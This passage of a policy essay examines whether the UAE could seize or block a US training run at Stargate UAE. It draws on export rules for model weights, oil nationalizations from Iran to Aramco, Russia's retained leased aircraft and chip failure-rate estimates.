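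Splitting a model between Abu Dhabi and the United States is nearly unworkable for training. Suppose the part in Abu Dhabi sends out 16,000 numbers for every token, at two bytes each, and one training step processes 10 million tokens. Each step would then send 320 gigabytes out of the country, and a run has many thousands of steps. To keep part of the model in the United States, the company would have to give up the cap on outgoing data. That part would also have to be substantial, because someone with nine-tenths of a model could probably train a replacement for the last tenth at a fraction of the original cost.

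### What US export law covers now

As of early December 2026, no general US export rule lists model weights as a controlled item. One did for 22 months, on paper.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced the export control on model weights in the last days of the Biden administration. It covered closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. Commerce rescinded it in the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. The rescission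 removed the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

If OpenAI trains a model in California and copies the weights to the UAE, the transfer is an export that US law can regulate. If it trains the model in Abu Dhabi, the weights are created there, so there is no such transfer. The 2025 rule addressed this by also covering certain weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. Now that this provision is gone, Washington's claim on weights trained in Abu Dhabi probably rests more on OpenAI being an American company than on the weights themselves.

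The November rule replaced the old controls with a restriction on renting out computing power. A data center anywhere in the world now needs a license to provide a company based in China with more than a set amount, equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. G42's privileges under the July rule don't exempt it, because that rule leaves restrictions on end uses in force. G42 therefore can't freely let a Chinese laboratory train a large model in Abu Dhabi. It can train its own, and if OpenAI or Microsoft chose to hand over a frontier model's weights, no listing of weights would require a license for it. (Restrictions on weapons uses and on particular recipients would still apply.)

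Washington can fill the gap quickly for one model at a time, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

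The letter came quickly partly because few people had to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could also loosen it in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 the department dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organizations. Four days later it withdrew the controls altogether. It reserved the right to bring them back, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

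The legal basis for Commerce's June letter is open to challenge. For years Commerce had held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export if the person couldn't download it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The June letter treated access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown's lawyers call this interpretation novel and point out that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce authority over remote access, which would be odd if Commerce already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada also sued to overturn the letter.

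Commerce might have an easier argument with weights in Abu Dhabi, because handing G42 a drive full of weights looks far more like a traditional export than answering a question over the internet does. But the letter would bind OpenAI, so it would have to arrive while OpenAI still controlled the weights. Once G42 had a readable copy, a license requirement could justify punishing somebody but wouldn't get the weights back.

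### What revoking the keys would achieve

Suppose Commerce orders OpenAI to stop a training run at Stargate UAE after G42 has locked out the American engineers. If the keys last 24 hours, OpenAI's staff in the United States can stop renewing them, and within a day the protected software erases its key and the run ends. This doesn't require anyone in Abu Dhabi to agree, and it works even if the cables don't.

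That would be a real halt, but it would not prevent a takeover, because protected mode is a setting and G42 could restart the servers in ordinary mode with other software.

The UAE would also have models to run, because developers publish the weights of many capable ones and nobody can revoke copies that have been widely downloaded. Abu Dhabi's own Technology Innovation Institute has released several under the name Falcon. G42 joined an alliance for open models started by Nvidia in July 2026, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that "frontier open models are essential", according to Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*. There are many commercial reasons to hold that view, and the UAE also has a strategic one, since an order from Washington could cut off its best models.

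Whether this matters depends on why Washington gave the order. If one particular model looked dangerous, revoking its keys is enough, and it makes little difference that G42 is running a weaker public model on the same chips a week later. If the order was part of a general pause on frontier training, the result is much worse, because the UAE could continue training an open model on a cluster that an American company had just vacated. Without OpenAI's code and researchers, the training run would probably be slower and less ambitious, but it would still be the kind of work that the pause was supposed to stop.

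Encryption keys protect the weights from G42, but they don't give OpenAI the files. If the two sides fall out while the only recent checkpoint is in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would be unable to retrieve months of expensive work without help from G42, which couldn't decrypt the files without OpenAI's keys. OpenAI might therefore hesitate to obey a halt order that could make it lose the whole training run.

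OpenAI can avoid this by keeping recent checkpoints in the United States. At 14 terabytes each, they are too large to send under a cap of a gigabyte a day, so OpenAI would have to open a separate, closely watched line for them or fly out encrypted drives. Either option would weaken security slightly, but it is probably worth it, because a company with a copy in the United States can revoke the keys on the first day of a crisis without losing the model.

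## Oil nationalizations from Iran in 1951 to Aramco

A country that seized a cluster after OpenAI had revoked its keys would have the machines, but it would still need foreigners for new chips and perhaps as customers. Iran was in a similar position in 1951, when it took over the world's largest oil refinery and then could sell very little oil. Twenty years later, Libya and Iraq seized foreign oil companies' property and profited from it. In 1973, the American managers of Aramco, which was mostly American-owned, carried out Saudi Arabia's oil embargo against the United States.

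### Iran takes the wells and loses the income

The British government owned just over half of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, which ran Iran's oil industry. Iran nationalized the industry by a law of March 20, 1951, which is the first item in the Iranian Embassy's *Some Documents on the Nationalization of the Oil Industry in Iran*.

Iran wanted the British technicians to stay. In late May an Iranian engineer, Kazem Hassibi, said the country would keep employing them until it had trained enough Iranians, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. A Tehran paper reported many job applications from oil experts elsewhere, so the Iranians had some reason to think they could find skilled staff.

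Iranian officials wanted tanker captains to sign receipts stating that the oil belonged to Iran, and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company refused. On June 26 Britain withdrew all its tankers from Abadan, the site of the refinery, and sent a cruiser, according to *American Foreign Policy in Growth and Action*. Without the tankers, the storage tanks filled up, and the refinery shut down that summer.

The technicians were the last to leave, in early October 1951. Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister, had ordered the remaining staff out in September, so the withdrawal was only partly Britain's own choice. The British official history, *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51*, calls the decision to withdraw every Englishman one of the heaviest that any British government had taken since the Second World War. A British consul wished the departing staff "a speedy return", in a message reprinted in The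 Mossadegh Project's *Text of Premier Mossadegh’s Order (Sept. 1951)*.

Anglo-Iranian then threatened to sue anyone who bought Iranian oil. In 1952 a tanker called the *Rose Mary* put in at Aden, a British colony, with a cargo from Abadan, and a court there awarded the oil to the company. Courts in Italy and Japan later sided with the buyers, but these buyers were small firms with few ships, unlike the large oil companies. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East* (US Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations, 1975) quotes the US Justice Department's claim in an antitrust case that seven of the large companies, including Anglo-Iranian, controlled the main oil fields outside the United States and the world's tanker transport.

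Iran's oil output fell from 666,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952, according to Daniel Yergin's *The Prize* (1991). Over the same two years, world output rose from 10.9 million to 13 million. Anglo-Iranian made up for the loss by producing more at its other refineries, as Norouzi (2025) notes in *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran*. Hardly anybody outside Iran went short of oil. In 1944, an American mission had predicted that for the next 10 to 15 years the Middle East would be able to produce up to four times as much oil as it could sell.

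Losing the technicians probably did less damage than losing the market. Iranian staff kept part of the refinery running for domestic customers, and could have produced much more if foreign buyers had been willing to collect it. Britain's most useful leverage in 1951 was therefore its influence over buyers and ships, which were outside Iran, where Iran could not seize them.

The British measures stopped Iran's oil exports within weeks, but reversing the takeover took much longer. Mossadegh's government was in constant financial trouble but held on for two years, until the Iranian military deposed him in August 1953 with secret help from the US Central Intelligence Agency. It is hard to say whether the boycott would have reversed the takeover without the coup.

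Under the settlement of 1954, Iran kept formal ownership of the oil, while a group of foreign companies ran the industry and shared the profits with the government. Anglo-Iranian, which had held the whole concession before 1951, got 40% of the group. Five large American companies took 35%, Shell 14%, a French company 6% and some smaller American firms the last 5%. Britain had used its leverage over Iran successfully, but it had needed American help and still lost most of the business, largely to American companies.

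### Libya and Iraq find buyers

By the early 1970s, little spare oil was left. In 1972 experts estimated that world supply could exceed demand by only half a million barrels a day, according to Aramco's company history (McMurray 2024, in *Energy to the World*). That was about 1% of world consumption. By then, a boycott like the one against Iran would have left the buyers short of oil too.

Libya was the first to exploit this. In the summer of 1970 its government limited how much oil foreign companies could pump, when damage to a pipeline in Syria had already made Europe more dependent on Libyan oil. Occidental Petroleum, an independent American company with little crude elsewhere, accepted higher prices and taxes by September, and the larger companies then did the same.

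In December 1971 Libya nationalized BP's share of a large oil field in retaliation for Britain's failure to stop Iran from occupying three islands in the Gulf. BP sued buyers of the oil, as it had in the 1950s, with little success. Libya found customers in Eastern Europe and elsewhere, and by September 1973 it had taken 51% of most other foreign producers. Its total output fell by about a third between 1970 and 1973, but largely because the government chose to limit production, and each barrel brought in more money.

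Iraq prepared more carefully before it nationalized the Kirkuk field on June 1, 1972. The field belonged to the Iraq Petroleum Company, whose owners were British, Dutch, French and American. The Soviet Union had already helped Iraq open another field and agreed to take some of the oil. Iraq also split the owners by offering the French partner a chance to keep buying its old share on good terms. Iraqis were doing most of the work at Kirkuk before the takeover. Iraq's oil output fell from 1.69 million barrels a day in 1971 to 1.47 million in 1972, then rose to 2.02 million in 1973, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The companies settled with Iraq in February 1973.

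Libya and Iraq had several advantages that Iran had lacked. The largest was probably the tight oil market, which made other buyers willing to risk a lawsuit to get the oil. Local engineers also mattered because they could keep the fields producing, but they would have helped Iraq little if it had nationalized during the glut of 1951.

### American managers and the embargo of October 1973

Saudi Arabia's oil company, Aramco, began as a wholly American business. In January 1973 the Saudi government acquired 25% of it. That left Exxon, Texaco and Chevron (as it was later named) with 22.5% each, and Mobil with 7.5%.

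US officials had long assumed that American oil companies in the Middle East would serve US interests, an assumption that Aramco tested in 1973. In January 1953 the State, Defense and Interior departments told the National Security Council that American oil operations in the region were "for all practical purposes, instruments of our foreign policy". The Senate subcommittee later said the State Department had believed that if American companies controlled the oil, the United States did too.

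Before the embargo, King Faisal of Saudi Arabia was already using Aramco to influence Washington. In 1973 he told the company's president, Frank Jungers, that American support for Israel was putting US interests at risk even in his kingdom. Jungers toured the United States to argue for a more balanced policy, met 38 chief executives and then gave the king a full account. Senator Frank Church said American oil companies had followed Faisal's instructions "and reported on their activities to the King", according to JTA, a Jewish news agency.

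Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Nixon proposed $2.2 billion in military aid for Israel, and on October 20 Saudi Arabia cut off all oil to the United States. It soon extended the ban to fuel for the US armed forces and told the oil companies to cooperate or face nationalization, according to the OSD Historical Office's *Rising Interests in the Persian Gulf*, a Pentagon history. The ban was serious for the Pentagon because in 1970 the Gulf had supplied 89% of the oil that US forces used in Southeast Asia.

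Aramco complied quickly. Its staff tracked every exported barrel so that none would reach a forbidden customer. Jungers later said, "We had no choice," and argued that full nationalization would have ended all American influence over Saudi oil. Senator Henry Jackson called Aramco's compliance a "flagrant case of corporate disloyalty". Time's *Shadow over Aramco* concluded that the American owners had lost control over every phase of the company's operations.

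A foreign king gave the order, and American managers immediately carried it out against their own country's navy. The host country kept the wells, the port, the revenue and the Americans' services.

A failed attempt to soften the ban shows how little Washington knew about Aramco's actions. In the winter the king secretly agreed to let fuel flow again to the US Sixth and Seventh Fleets. The oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, told Jungers this in front of his own deputy and asked that no books in Saudi Arabia record the deliveries. Jungers then called in the ministry's local staff and told them to arrange the supplies. They hadn't heard of the order, so one of them flew to Europe to ask Yamani, who denied it, and the deliveries stopped. The US ambassador, James Akins (1974), learned this from Yamani and reported it in *Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State*. Aramco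 hadn't told the embassy about the arrangement or its collapse, and Akins suspected the company might be hiding its part in this.

Washington had few other options. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted a plan to seize oil fields, and he said years later that he had a preferred target: "I was prepared to seize Abu Dhabi." But the United States had no combat-ready forces in the area, and in January 1974 he admitted that the contingency plan was very poor. Threats didn't help much either. When Secretary of State Henry Kissinger hinted at countermeasures in November 1973, the Saudi foreign minister replied that this made it harder to lift the embargo, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The embargo ended in March 1974, after Kissinger negotiated a disengagement between Israel and Egypt.

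The oil companies had more freedom outside Saudi Arabia. The Arab producers also embargoed the Netherlands, so Shell and others tripled deliveries of Nigerian oil to the Dutch and doubled deliveries of Iranian oil, according to the journalist Anthony Sampson. The Dutch shortage was no worse than average. A host country could control what left its own ports but not what the same companies did with other countries' oil. An AI company with clusters on several continents could similarly protect its customers by moving their work elsewhere.

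Aramco's conduct in 1973 is only limited evidence that OpenAI would obey Abu Dhabi over Washington. Washington never gave Aramco a binding order to keep supplying the fleets, so the company did not have to choose between two legal commands. More importantly, Saudi Arabia wanted Aramco to stop deliveries, while in a dispute over a US order to halt work, the host would want the American company to continue. It is much harder to force a company to keep working than to force it to stop. Iran could not make the British run the Abadan refinery, and an Emirati minister could not easily make an engineer in San Francisco restart a training run.

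The stronger lesson from Aramco is how it behaved before a crisis. The company had one source of crude oil and badly wanted to keep it, so it lobbied the US government on Saudi Arabia's behalf and told the US embassy very little. An American operator with most of its computing power in one Gulf state might do the same. Washington could then be relying on that operator for both information and the fastest way to stop the work.

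### Buying Aramco and keeping the Americans

Saudi Arabia bought Aramco in stages and never needed to seize it. Yamani had argued since the late 1960s that producing countries should buy shares in the companies, because sudden nationalizations would make the countries compete to sell oil, which would lower the price. The agreement that took effect in 1973 would have raised the Saudi share gradually to 51% by 1982. After the embargo that no longer seemed enough, and the government took 60% in 1974 and full ownership in 1980. The American partners still helped run the company, and it became Saudi Aramco only in 1988.

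The foreign employees stayed, and many more arrived. In 1971 Aramco had 10,107 employees, of whom 1,783 were foreigners. In 1976, when the government was the majority owner, it had 20,067 employees, of whom 5,230 were foreigners. The company was growing faster than it could train Saudis.

Saudis were meanwhile taking over more of Aramco's management and supervisory jobs. In 1972 they held only 12% of management posts. Yamani had a confidential chart made, known as the "greening of Aramco", that showed in green the executive jobs Saudis held and in green stripes those a Saudi could take over within two years. McMurray writes that the chart stayed in a safe except when couriers carried it to Riyadh by hand. By 1976, Saudis held 46% of supervisory positions.

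In 1951 Iran took the oil companies' property before learning the business, and lost its foreign staff and customers. Saudi Arabia took over Aramco in steps over seven years, none drastic enough to provoke a boycott. It kept the foreign staff and customers while it learned the business, and by the time it owned everything, it could replace nearly anything the American companies could withdraw.

Abu Dhabi signed the same participation agreement on the same day as Saudi Arabia. It also raised its stake in its main oil concessions to 60% in the 1970s, but left the other 40% with foreign companies for decades. This is the closest precedent from the host of Stargate UAE itself, and it suggests that Washington should watch for a slow rise in G42's share of the chips, logins and skilled jobs at least as closely as for a sudden seizure.

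### Raymond Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard Business School, had a name for what was happening to the oil companies. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), he described an "obsolescing bargain", which works roughly as follows:

1. Before the investment, the company can go elsewhere and nobody knows whether the project will succeed, so the host offers generous terms.
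2. The company builds. The money is now sunk, meaning that the company can't get it back by leaving.
3. The project succeeds. The risk that justified the generous terms has gone, and local officials and engineers have learned how the business works.
4. The host demands more, and the company agrees as long as staying is still better than leaving.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a site that brings in $3 billion a year and costs $1 billion a year to run. Before it builds, the company will insist on keeping enough of the $2 billion annual surplus to recover its investment. Once the site is built, the host can take almost all of that surplus without seizing the site, and the company will still stay because it would earn nothing by leaving.

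Stephen Kobrin, a political scientist, counted 511 acts of forced divestment by governments in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976 (*Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs*, 1980). Michael Minor (1994) found that such seizures had nearly stopped by the late 1980s.

*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), a statistical study by Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin, found that between 1960 and 2006 governments were more likely to nationalize oil when prices were high and political institutions were weak. High prices increase the gain from seizing oil assets, and a ruler can seize them more easily when no court or parliament can restrain him. Paasha Mahdavi's *Why Do Leaders Nationalize the Oil Industry?* (2014) found much the same, and added that nationalizations came in waves, when other countries had already nationalized and retaliation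 looked unlikely.

The UAE has some of these risk factors. Few institutions there could stop the ruling family from taking over a cluster, and a worldwide chip shortage would make a cluster more valuable, just as high oil prices make a well more valuable. But retaliation looks far more likely than it did for oil producers in 1973, and no state has yet shown others that it can seize a large AI cluster without being punished.

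Vernon's theory fits some industries better than others. In *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987), Kobrin examined 563 foreign subsidiaries of American manufacturers and found that their bargaining position did not steadily weaken over time the way oil and mining companies' did. A manufacturer that keeps bringing in new technology still has something to offer or withhold long after it has built the factory.

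An AI cluster has some of both. The buildings and power plants are sunk investments for decades, but in Abu Dhabi the host is paying for them. The American side supplies the chips and can bargain again with each new generation. By then the UAE would have spent billions on halls and turbines that are useless for AI without new chips, so the bargain at Stargate UAE could shift against the host over time.

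### How far the comparison with oil holds

Comparisons between oil and computing power are popular in Washington. The preamble to the Pax Silica Declaration, a State Department initiative on AI supply chains, describes computing power and minerals as the basis of this century's economy, as oil and steel were of the last. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes*, a commentary by Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin, accepts much of the parallel, since both resources need huge upfront investments and support armies as well as civilian economies. But they argue that oil can be captured at a single geographic point, while computing power depends on chips, software, energy and data centers, so nobody could dominate it with an embargo like that of 1973.

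In 1973 the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, produced 53% of the world's oil, according to Fortune (2023). Today the United States has about the same share of the world's computing capacity, and the Gulf has a small one. An embargo by Abu Dhabi could therefore inconvenience particular American companies but does not seem able to cause a general shortage. The Gulf's small share is less reassuring if the aim is to halt frontier AI training, because a single site with enough chips for a frontier run would defeat the halt.

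Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) traces the chip deals back to 1933, when Standard Oil of California won its concession in Saudi Arabia. It describes the Gulf monarchies as junior partners who have served American finance for decades and now serve Silicon Valley. It also argues that they are unlikely to become independent AI powers soon, because they lack enough skilled staff and today's best chips may be out of date within five to seven years.

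This aging is the biggest difference from oil. A government that seizes a good oil field can wait out a boycott because the field produces for decades, whereas a seized cluster loses value every month.

The gain from seizing the chips isn't negligible, though. If the UAE receives 500,000 chips a year, the quota that Patel and colleagues described, and each chip lasts four years, then after four years of deliveries the country will contain 2 million chips with an average of two years left. Seizing them all would give the state 4 million chip-years of computing. If G42 owns a fifth of the chips, its 400,000 provide 400,000 chip-years every year for as long as deliveries continue. On these assumptions, the seizure would be worth ten years of G42's normal share.

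But newer chips are better, and a seized cluster would never get them. If performance doubles every two years, the seizure is worth only about five years of G42's normal share. The calculation leaves out the rent American companies pay, the locks they might put on the chips, and any punishment besides the loss of supplies. Still, it suggests that the threat to withhold future chips is weaker than it sounds. For the threat to work, the UAE would have to believe Washington would keep up the ban for at least five years, longer than a presidential term.

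An oil producer also needs buyers. Iran had far more oil than it could use at home, so it lost its export income when the tankers stopped coming. A government can use computing power itself, to train a model, run public services or equip its armed forces, without ships or foreign customers. A boycott, the measure that worked best against Iran, would therefore do little to stop a training run in Abu Dhabi. It would do more against a host that wanted to earn money from the chips, because Western companies would be unlikely to rent them from a state that had just seized them, though Chinese companies might.

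Model weights have no real equivalent in the oil business. Anglo-Iranian couldn't take its oil fields home or make the oil worthless before it left. OpenAI could come close to making its weights worthless to a host country by revoking the keys to its models, which would give Washington a much faster means of pressure than Britain had. But the host could also copy the weights in readable form. It would then have an asset that never wears out and that it could give to any number of friends, whereas each barrel from Abadan could go to only one customer.

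Washington clearly has more control over supply than the oil companies had. Drilling skills were never very scarce. Iran had applications from foreign experts within weeks, and Iraq could turn to the Soviet Union. For leading AI chips, a host country depends mainly on Nvidia, which relies on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for most of its production. The US can put pressure on both companies. A host could replace staff more easily than chips, as YMTC did after its American staff left in 2022, but the new staff would be working with aging machines.

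In this respect the chip market looks more like the oil market of 1951 than that of 1973, because a few companies control what the host country needs and it has no good alternative. The oil companies lost that position partly because new buyers appeared and partly because they stopped acting together. Once Huawei or another Chinese supplier has enough good chips to export, it could give the UAE an alternative, as Soviet and French buyers did for Iraq. An American company could also give in first, as Occidental, which had little oil outside Libya, did in 1970. An American AI company that relied on Abu Dhabi for most of its computing power would be in the same position.

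## Leased aircraft kept by Russia after 2022

An airliner is more like an AI chip than a captured oil well, because it depends on a few foreign companies for parts, software and specialist maintenance. In March 2022 Russia kept several hundred jets that its airlines had leased from abroad, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supporting them. Four years later, about four-fifths of the planes at Russia's largest airlines were still flying.

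### Two weeks in 2022

Under a lease, the airline flies the plane and pays rent, while the leasing company (the lessor) still owns it. In April 2022 Russia had 1,287 passenger planes, about 700 of them leased from foreign companies, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023). Dagaeva's *Turbulent Times* (2023) puts the market value of the leased fleet at more than $10 billion.

*Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), a judgment of the High Court in London, reconstructs how the lessors lost their aircraft. The United States tightened its export controls on aircraft and parts on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. An EU ban took effect two days later but gave existing leases until March 28 to wind down. On February 26, AerCap, an Irish company and the world's largest aircraft lessor, asked its Russian customers to fly its planes to France, Spain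 or Ireland. By March 10 it had terminated all their leases.

The Russian government used the same two weeks to keep the planes:

- On February 27 the press reported a warning from the prosecutor general that helping a foreign organization against Russia's security could be treason, with up to 20 years in prison.
- On March 5 the aviation regulator "recommended" that airlines stop flying foreign-registered leased planes abroad, where lessors might seize them.
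- On March 10 a ban on exporting aircraft and engines took effect.
- On March 14 President Putin signed Law 56-FZ, which let the regulator certify foreign-leased planes as airworthy. A follow-up resolution let airlines register them in Russia without the lessor's consent.

Bermuda, where many of the jets were registered, suspended their airworthiness certificates on March 12. That would normally ground a plane, but Russia issued its own certificates. By March 22 it had moved almost 800 aircraft to its register, according to the transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev.

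Some airlines would have preferred to return the planes. Azur Air told AerCap that one of its jets would land in Egypt, where the airline would "pull some of the circuit plugs" and report a technical fault so that AerCap could have the plane arrested. The plan worked, but Egypt, under Russian pressure, did not release the jet to AerCap for months. AerCap recovered only one plane from an uncooperative airline, and that plane was in Turkey. In June 2022, AerCap got a court order to hold an Aeroflot jet in Sri Lanka, but the authorities released it four days later, after Russia threatened the country's oil and gas supplies.

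Savelyev later said that lessors had demanded 595 planes and that Russia had lost 75, about a quarter of which had been abroad for maintenance. Undisputed title helped the lessors only when a plane was outside Russia, and usually only when the airline helped too. OpenAI would have fewer chances in Abu Dhabi, because a cluster never leaves the country. OpenAI might find a technician willing to shut the cluster down, but the UAE could threaten that technician with prison, as Russia threatened its airline managers.

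### Money instead of planes

In late 2023 AerCap received $1.3 billion in settlements with Russian airlines and a Russian insurer. Dubai Aerospace Enterprise, another lessor, received $119 million. Some of these settlements transferred title, so Russia came to own planes it had taken without permission.

The lessors also claimed on their own insurance. The London case covered 147 aircraft and 16 engines insured for more than $4.5 billion, according to the High Court's summary of its ruling, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). The insurers disagreed about who had caused the loss, because the "all risks" insurers would have to pay if the airlines had decided to keep the planes, and the "war risks" insurers would if the Russian state had. Mr Justice Butcher ruled in June 2025 that the state's export ban was the cause, and that the lessors had lost the planes on March 10, 2022.

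AerCap won $1.035 billion for 116 aircraft and 15 engines, about half of what it had sought under its broader cover, according to PropertyCasualty360's *UK court permits war risk insurers to appeal Russia jet ruling* (2026). On March 31, 2026, three groups of insurers got permission to appeal, partly on whether there had been a total loss (7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal*). AerCap's recoveries from all sources reached $3 billion in 2026, more than it had set aside for the loss, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AerCap more than recovered its aviation loss*.

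Insurance could protect an American AI company in the same way. It would do nothing for a government trying to stop a training run.

### Four years on scavenged and smuggled parts

A Russian government plan from June 2022 forecast that at least 70% of the foreign fleet would remain operational until the end of 2025. Putin sounded less optimistic that September, when he asked how long the planes would last: "one year, two, three?"

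Russian airlines carried 95 million passengers in 2022, 14% fewer than in 2021, while the state spent about $4.5 billion supporting them. Dagaeva cites an estimate by the airlines' association that they would have carried 74 million without subsidies. The government also legalized "cannibalization", taking parts from one plane to repair another.

Other parts came through third countries. Reuters found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, through middlemen in countries including Tajikistan, Turkey, China and the UAE (Cyprus Mail's *How Russia keeps its fleet of Western jets in the air* (2023)). The Finnish broadcaster Yle counted about 4,000 shipments of Boeing and Airbus parts up to September 2024, according to Air Data News' *Russia reportedly received €1 billion in spare parts*. About a third came from the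 UAE. Traders in the UAE, which hosts Stargate UAE, therefore already know how to get embargoed American parts to a customer, but if the UAE itself were embargoed, they would need to buy from a different country.

Russia's airline fleet shrank slowly. Airlines retired 58 planes in 2024, leaving 1,138 (Volokita's *Russian airlines lost 58 aircraft in one year due to sanctions* (2025)). In October 2025 the regulator counted 1,135 planes and estimated that, at worst, another 339 would be retired by 2030. Only 109 of those would be foreign, and some of the domestic ones were already 60 years old (Interfax's *Federal Air Transport Agency expects over 300 airplanes, 200 helicopters to retire* (2025)).

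The number of retired planes understates the problem, because a plane can sit in a hangar for a year and still count as part of the fleet. In the summer of 2026, 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines were not flying, according to Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026). That is 19%, roughly double the normal rate, so sanctions had perhaps taken another tenth of the fleet out of service.

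The newest planes were the hardest to keep flying. In November 2024, S7, Russia's largest private airline, had 31 of its 39 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets on the ground, according to The Moscow Times (2024). By contrast, Pobeda, a budget airline, was flying all 42 of its Boeing 737s in 2026. Long-haul jets were also hard to keep flying, because fewer exist worldwide to take parts from. United24 Media's *Sanctions ground over a third of Russia's long-haul passenger planes* reports that Aeroflot had 17 of its 59 under maintenance early in 2026.

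The harm to safety is less clear. Russia had fewer accidents in 2022 and 2023 than in 2021, an unusually bad year. But by December 2024, safety incidents involving passenger planes had risen by 30%, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia revealed to have built just 7 of the 108 passenger planes* (2024). Capacity was also tight by early 2026, when airlines were filling 89.5% of seats and moving planes from domestic routes to more profitable international ones, according to www1.ru (2026).

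Russia could not replace the fleet. It had planned to build 108 airliners by 2024, but completed only seven for airlines, all Superjets made with stockpiled components. Even the Superjets need new engines, because the originals were partly French (Meduza's *Aeroflot fears Superjet fleet will shrink without state help replacing engines* (2026)). By October 2026 Russia was asking Vietnam to lease it planes with crews and maintenance (Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026)). In November it was planning a ticket surcharge to fund its aircraft industry.

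Boeing and Airbus needed no help from anyone in Russia to stop delivering new planes. To ground the planes already there, they had to wait for parts to wear out, which Russian mechanics could delay.

### How fast a 100,000-chip cluster would shrink

The same cutoff would affect a seized AI cluster when its hardware failed. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. It attributes 148 of them to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory, a total of 220.

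Running 16,384 chips for 54 days equals about 2,424 chip-years. The annual failure rate *r* is therefore 220 ÷ 2,424, or 9.1%. If the rate stays constant, the share of chips still working after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*).

To apply this to a seized cluster of 100,000 chips, assume that:

- every such failure destroys the chip for good, which is too harsh, since some chips would work again after a reset or repair;
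- the rate doesn't rise as the chips age, which may be too generous;
- the host gets no spare chips but keeps the power, cooling and network running;
- the host can move working chips between servers to fill the gaps.

The last assumption is the chip version of cannibalization. An H100 normally sits in a server with seven others. If the host had to abandon the whole server whenever one chip died, the cluster would shrink eight times as fast at first.

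For a second estimate, *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. The last two rows of the table treat all of these failures as permanent losses of computing power.

| Chips still usable, out of 100,000 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's rate, host moves chips between servers | 95,600 | 91,300 | 83,400 |
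| Meta's rate, host abandons the whole server | 69,600 | 48,400 | 23,400 |
| IBM's lower rate, 2% a month | 88,600 | 78,500 | 61,600 |
| IBM's higher rate, 5% a month | 73,500 | 54,000 | 29,200 |

The range is wide, and the true figure could lie outside it. Failure rates in one cluster of 16,000 older chips varied sevenfold over time, according to *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025). But six months after the cutoff, the host would still have about 70,000 chips even in the second row, which is the worst case at that point. In the first row, a 90-day training run would lose only about 2,200 of its 100,000 chips, so it would finish long before the lack of spares stopped it.

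Interruptions would cause trouble sooner than dead chips would. Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about once every half hour, which matches the estimate in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Meta's software handled nearly all of its interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. A host without comparable software would spend much of its first month restarting the job. It could reduce the problem by running several smaller jobs, each with fewer chips that could fail.

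### Cooling, cables and newer chips

Other equipment could wear out before the chips do. *MCCL* (2026) considers a cluster in which each link between a network card and a switch lasts five years on average. With 100,000 links, about 18% would fail within a year, twice the share of chips that would fail at Meta's rate. But many companies, including Chinese ones, make cables and optical transceivers, so the host could replace them much more easily than Nvidia's chips.

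A broken cooling pump can shut down many chips at once. Even in normal operation, midday heat made Meta's training speed vary by 1% to 2% over the day. Abu Dhabi is hotter than most places where companies train models, though its engineers have plenty of experience with industrial cooling.

Losing specialists could do more damage. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of chips where engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by finding recurring faults and removing bad machines before large runs. If engineers with these skills left with the American operator, failures might become much more frequent, even with the same chips.

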